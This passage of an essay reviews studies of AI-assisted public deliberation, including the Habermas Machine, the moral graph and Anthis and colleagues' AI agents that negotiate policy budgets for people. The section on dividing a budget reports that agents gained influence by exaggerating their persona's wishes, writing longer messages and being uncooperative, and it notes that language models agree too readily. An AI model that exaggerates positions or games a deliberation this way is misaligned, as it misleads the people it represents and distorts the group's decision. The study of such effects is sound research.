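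Part of this agreement may come from how the method defines a value. It excludes "pro-life" and "pro-choice" because it treats them as ideological commitments. A participant who thinks the chatbot should tell the girl to obey her religious leader might end up with a card about helping her find wise people to talk to. That card is much easier for everyone else to accept, but it leaves out the instruction to obey. The fact that 89% felt well represented is good evidence that most participants recognised themselves in their cards, but weaker evidence that the cards kept everything that divided them, because people in a long interview with a helpful chatbot may not notice what it has left out.

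The study also stopped before the last step, training a model on the graph, so it could not show whether participants would have liked the resulting chatbot. Progress since then has been slow. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which all three inventors of the moral graph co-wrote with many others, describes structured models of people's values as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. It also points out that nobody can ask people to compare everything, so whoever picks the comparisons needs a theory of what values are. The paper uses this argument against researchers who treat preferences as neutral data, but the argument applies equally to the moral graph.

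### Letting AI draft the agreement

In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of deliberation. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group then sees the draft predicted to have the most support, criticises it and receives a revised version.

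More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead, and the views of people in the same group tended to move closer together. The practical advantage of software is that it can serve thousands of groups at once.

People may prefer one text to another even if it wouldn't help anyone decide. A system that picks the draft with the highest predicted support will tend to favour wording that nobody minds, which is often vague. Members can object to vague wording in the round of criticism, but only if they want a more precise statement that some of them would reject.

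Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that AI-written summaries often under-represent minority views. They want AI to help people understand and answer one another, but leave the conclusions to them. Their warning is about such summaries in general, and Tessler and colleagues had earlier found that the Habermas Machine's revised statements did take account of dissenting members.

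Another approach is to leave the disagreement unresolved and help the losing side accept the decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 people recruited online. An AI interviewed participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and their opinions on work, including whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Some participants then explored a display that placed everyone on a scale from opposition to support. They could click on a person and hear, in that person's own voice, the experiences behind the opinion.

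Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display still considered the decisions more legitimate, and other participants more rational, than those who had not used it did. They did not become consistently more curious about people on the other side or more willing to talk to them. Nobody's wages depended on the outcome, which makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept. But the experiment suggests that a group can reach a decision that most will accept without finding a statement everyone likes.

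### Agents that agreed at once

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system in which an AI agent interviews a person about a policy and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. A separate "Policy Writer" drafts the group's policy and revises it after each round. With this system, one person could take part in many discussions, including technical ones that would otherwise require days of training.

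The researchers first tried this without any people. They had a language model write life stories for 368 imaginary Americans. AI agents interviewed these personas, then represented them in groups of five. In 1,000 discussions, the groups drew up rules for AI swarms, which are large teams of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

The policies had a lot in common. Of the 1,000, 916 required a human to approve some kind of action before the swarm took it. Only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem, and ten penalised false reports or sabotage. Personas also felt fairly well represented by the policy of a group they had not been in. They found the rule they most wanted in it 69% of the time, compared with 90% for their own group's policy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well it represented them at 3.97 on average, compared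 with 4.65 for their own.

This result is about language models, which often agree too readily, so it doesn't prove that people would have done the same. But people have done something similar, as with the Scottish assembly's broad recommendations and the blandest principles in the constitution the public helped write for Anthropic. Almost everyone can support a statement like "A human must approve risky actions" until someone has to say which actions are risky and how long the work should wait for approval.

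### Dividing a budget

To get real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues made the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that an agent could give more to one only by giving less to another. On privacy, for example, the priorities were asking for people's consent before using their data, limiting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and letting people own their data and be paid for it.

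The researchers measured an agent's success by comparing the final budget with the one its persona had wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

Suppose a persona wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. This sum counts each dollar that moves twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the formula halves it to 20. That means 20% of the money would have to move to turn one budget into the other, and the similarity is 100 minus 20, or 80.

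A group could score 80 by splitting the budget evenly, without listening to anyone, so the useful comparison is with groups the persona was not in. In 6,000 discussions between agents based on Google's Gemini models, the final budget's similarity to the persona's averaged 75.0 points, compared with 68.8 for other groups' budgets on the same topic, so an agent's presence raised the score by about six points.

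Some instructions to the agent made a noticeable difference to this.

| Instruction or condition | Effect on similarity |
|---|---|
| Write longer messages | 0.36 points more for every 10 extra words |
| Be less cooperative | 0.34 points more for each step on a 10-point scale |
| State the persona's wishes in numbers | 2.5 points more |
| Exaggerate those numbers | 2.1 points more than with no numbers |
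| Speak later in each round | 0.44 points more for each place |
| Argue from logic rather than personal stories | No clear effect |

The instructions on length ranged from five to 100 words, so the agents told to write the most gained about 3.4 points over those told to write the least. That is more than half of what a persona gained by having an agent at all. The quality of an argument has little to do with its length and nothing to do with the order in which agents speak. Another run of almost 6,000 discussions, with models from five companies, found effects in the same directions. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the rest and those based on Mistral Large had less, so people who could choose their own agent might gain influence by choosing one from the right company.

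These results come from simulated personas, so the numbers in the table should not be used to predict what happens in a town hall. Real people often have the same trouble with dominant speakers, though, as the experiments on women's speaking time showed. The results also show that someone who learns how the system works could exploit it. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested this.

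### What 746 people thought of it

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget, in random order and on different topics. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy without any discussion. The other four participants in every process were simulated, so in the "direct discussion" one person talked with four AI agents.

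People liked speaking for themselves best, rating it 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that the agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But they asked about satisfaction in three ways, and the satisfaction percentage depends on which question is used. The first two columns below give each method's lead over the single model in standard deviations.

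| Question | Agent | Direct discussion | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, so the ranking is reliable. The claim that agents provide about two thirds of the benefit of taking part is much less reliable.

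Nobody in the study had an ordinary human discussion, so these figures don't show how people would compare one with an agent. When the researchers asked participants to imagine such a discussion, half preferred the agent and half preferred talking to people. Some had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, which may have made direct discussion less attractive than it would be among neighbours.

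Participants mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Participants liked being represented more when they happened to get a less cooperative agent. This could become a problem, because the same trait gave simulated personas more influence. If everyone asks for a stubborn agent, no one gains an advantage and agreement becomes harder. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system.

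The budgets participants wanted also moved by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agents' discussion. Part of this movement is probably noise, because people seldom divide the same budget the same way twice, and the study had no comparison group that answered again without a discussion. The difference between the two figures is better evidence, and it suggests that people reconsider a little more when they do the arguing themselves. Getting people to reconsider is one of the main reasons for holding a deliberation.

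### Do forced trade-offs solve the problem?

A fixed budget exposes disagreements that a list of principles hides. The organisers of Alternatives for Washington followed their vote on goals with one on budget priorities for the same reason, and OpenAI used a milder version when it had people rank four replies. But someone has to write the options, which gives the organiser a good deal of control over the answer.

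The privacy budget shows how the list of options can affect the answers. Three of its four priorities are about the personal data that goes into AI, and only one is about government surveillance. A person who cares equally about all four will give 75% of the money to data and 25% to surveillance. If the researchers had listed two priorities for each subject, the same person would have split the money evenly. A newspaper could report either split as what the public wants, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

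Anthis and colleagues also chose wording that would spread the personas' money roughly evenly across the four priorities. This was sensible for an experiment on influence, since agents can't compete over a question everyone answers the same way. But the amount of disagreement was therefore partly a product of the design, so the budgets don't measure how divided Americans are about AI.

Some of the priorities can't sensibly share a budget. On biological research, one option was to restrict the use of AI tightly to make bioweapons harder to build, and another was to let scientists use it without tight restrictions. It is unclear what a government should do if each option gets 50%. A person who thinks AI must never help anyone build a bioweapon wants a firm limit and would not be satisfied with a partial one.

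The list of options can also leave out something people want. On the economy, participants could allocate money to growth, laws to protect human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies or a universal basic income. They could not allocate any to more free time, which the Belgian panel had wanted, and the finished budget would not show that this option was missing.

A budget also doesn't record people's reasons, an objection Edelman and colleagues make to preference data in general. Two people might both give 40% to restrictions on biological research, one because they fear terrorism and the other because they fear a laboratory accident. Better screening of customers who order dangerous materials might satisfy the first person but not the second. An interview like the one used for the moral graph would have revealed this difference.

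These faults are easier to fix than vagueness. Participants could first propose the priorities themselves, as they do on Polis, and then divide the money. Organisers could also treat firm limits separately from spending, and ask each participant to explain their budget in a sentence.

Organisers would still need to check how much the list of options affects the result. Surveys before and after a discussion, like those in Meta's forums, can't show this because both use the same list. An organiser could instead give half the participants the original privacy options and the other half a version with two options on surveillance. If the share for surveillance rises from 25% to 50%, the first figure mostly reflected the number of options. If it stays near 25%, participants probably care more about how AI uses their data than about surveillance, and officials can give the figure more weight.
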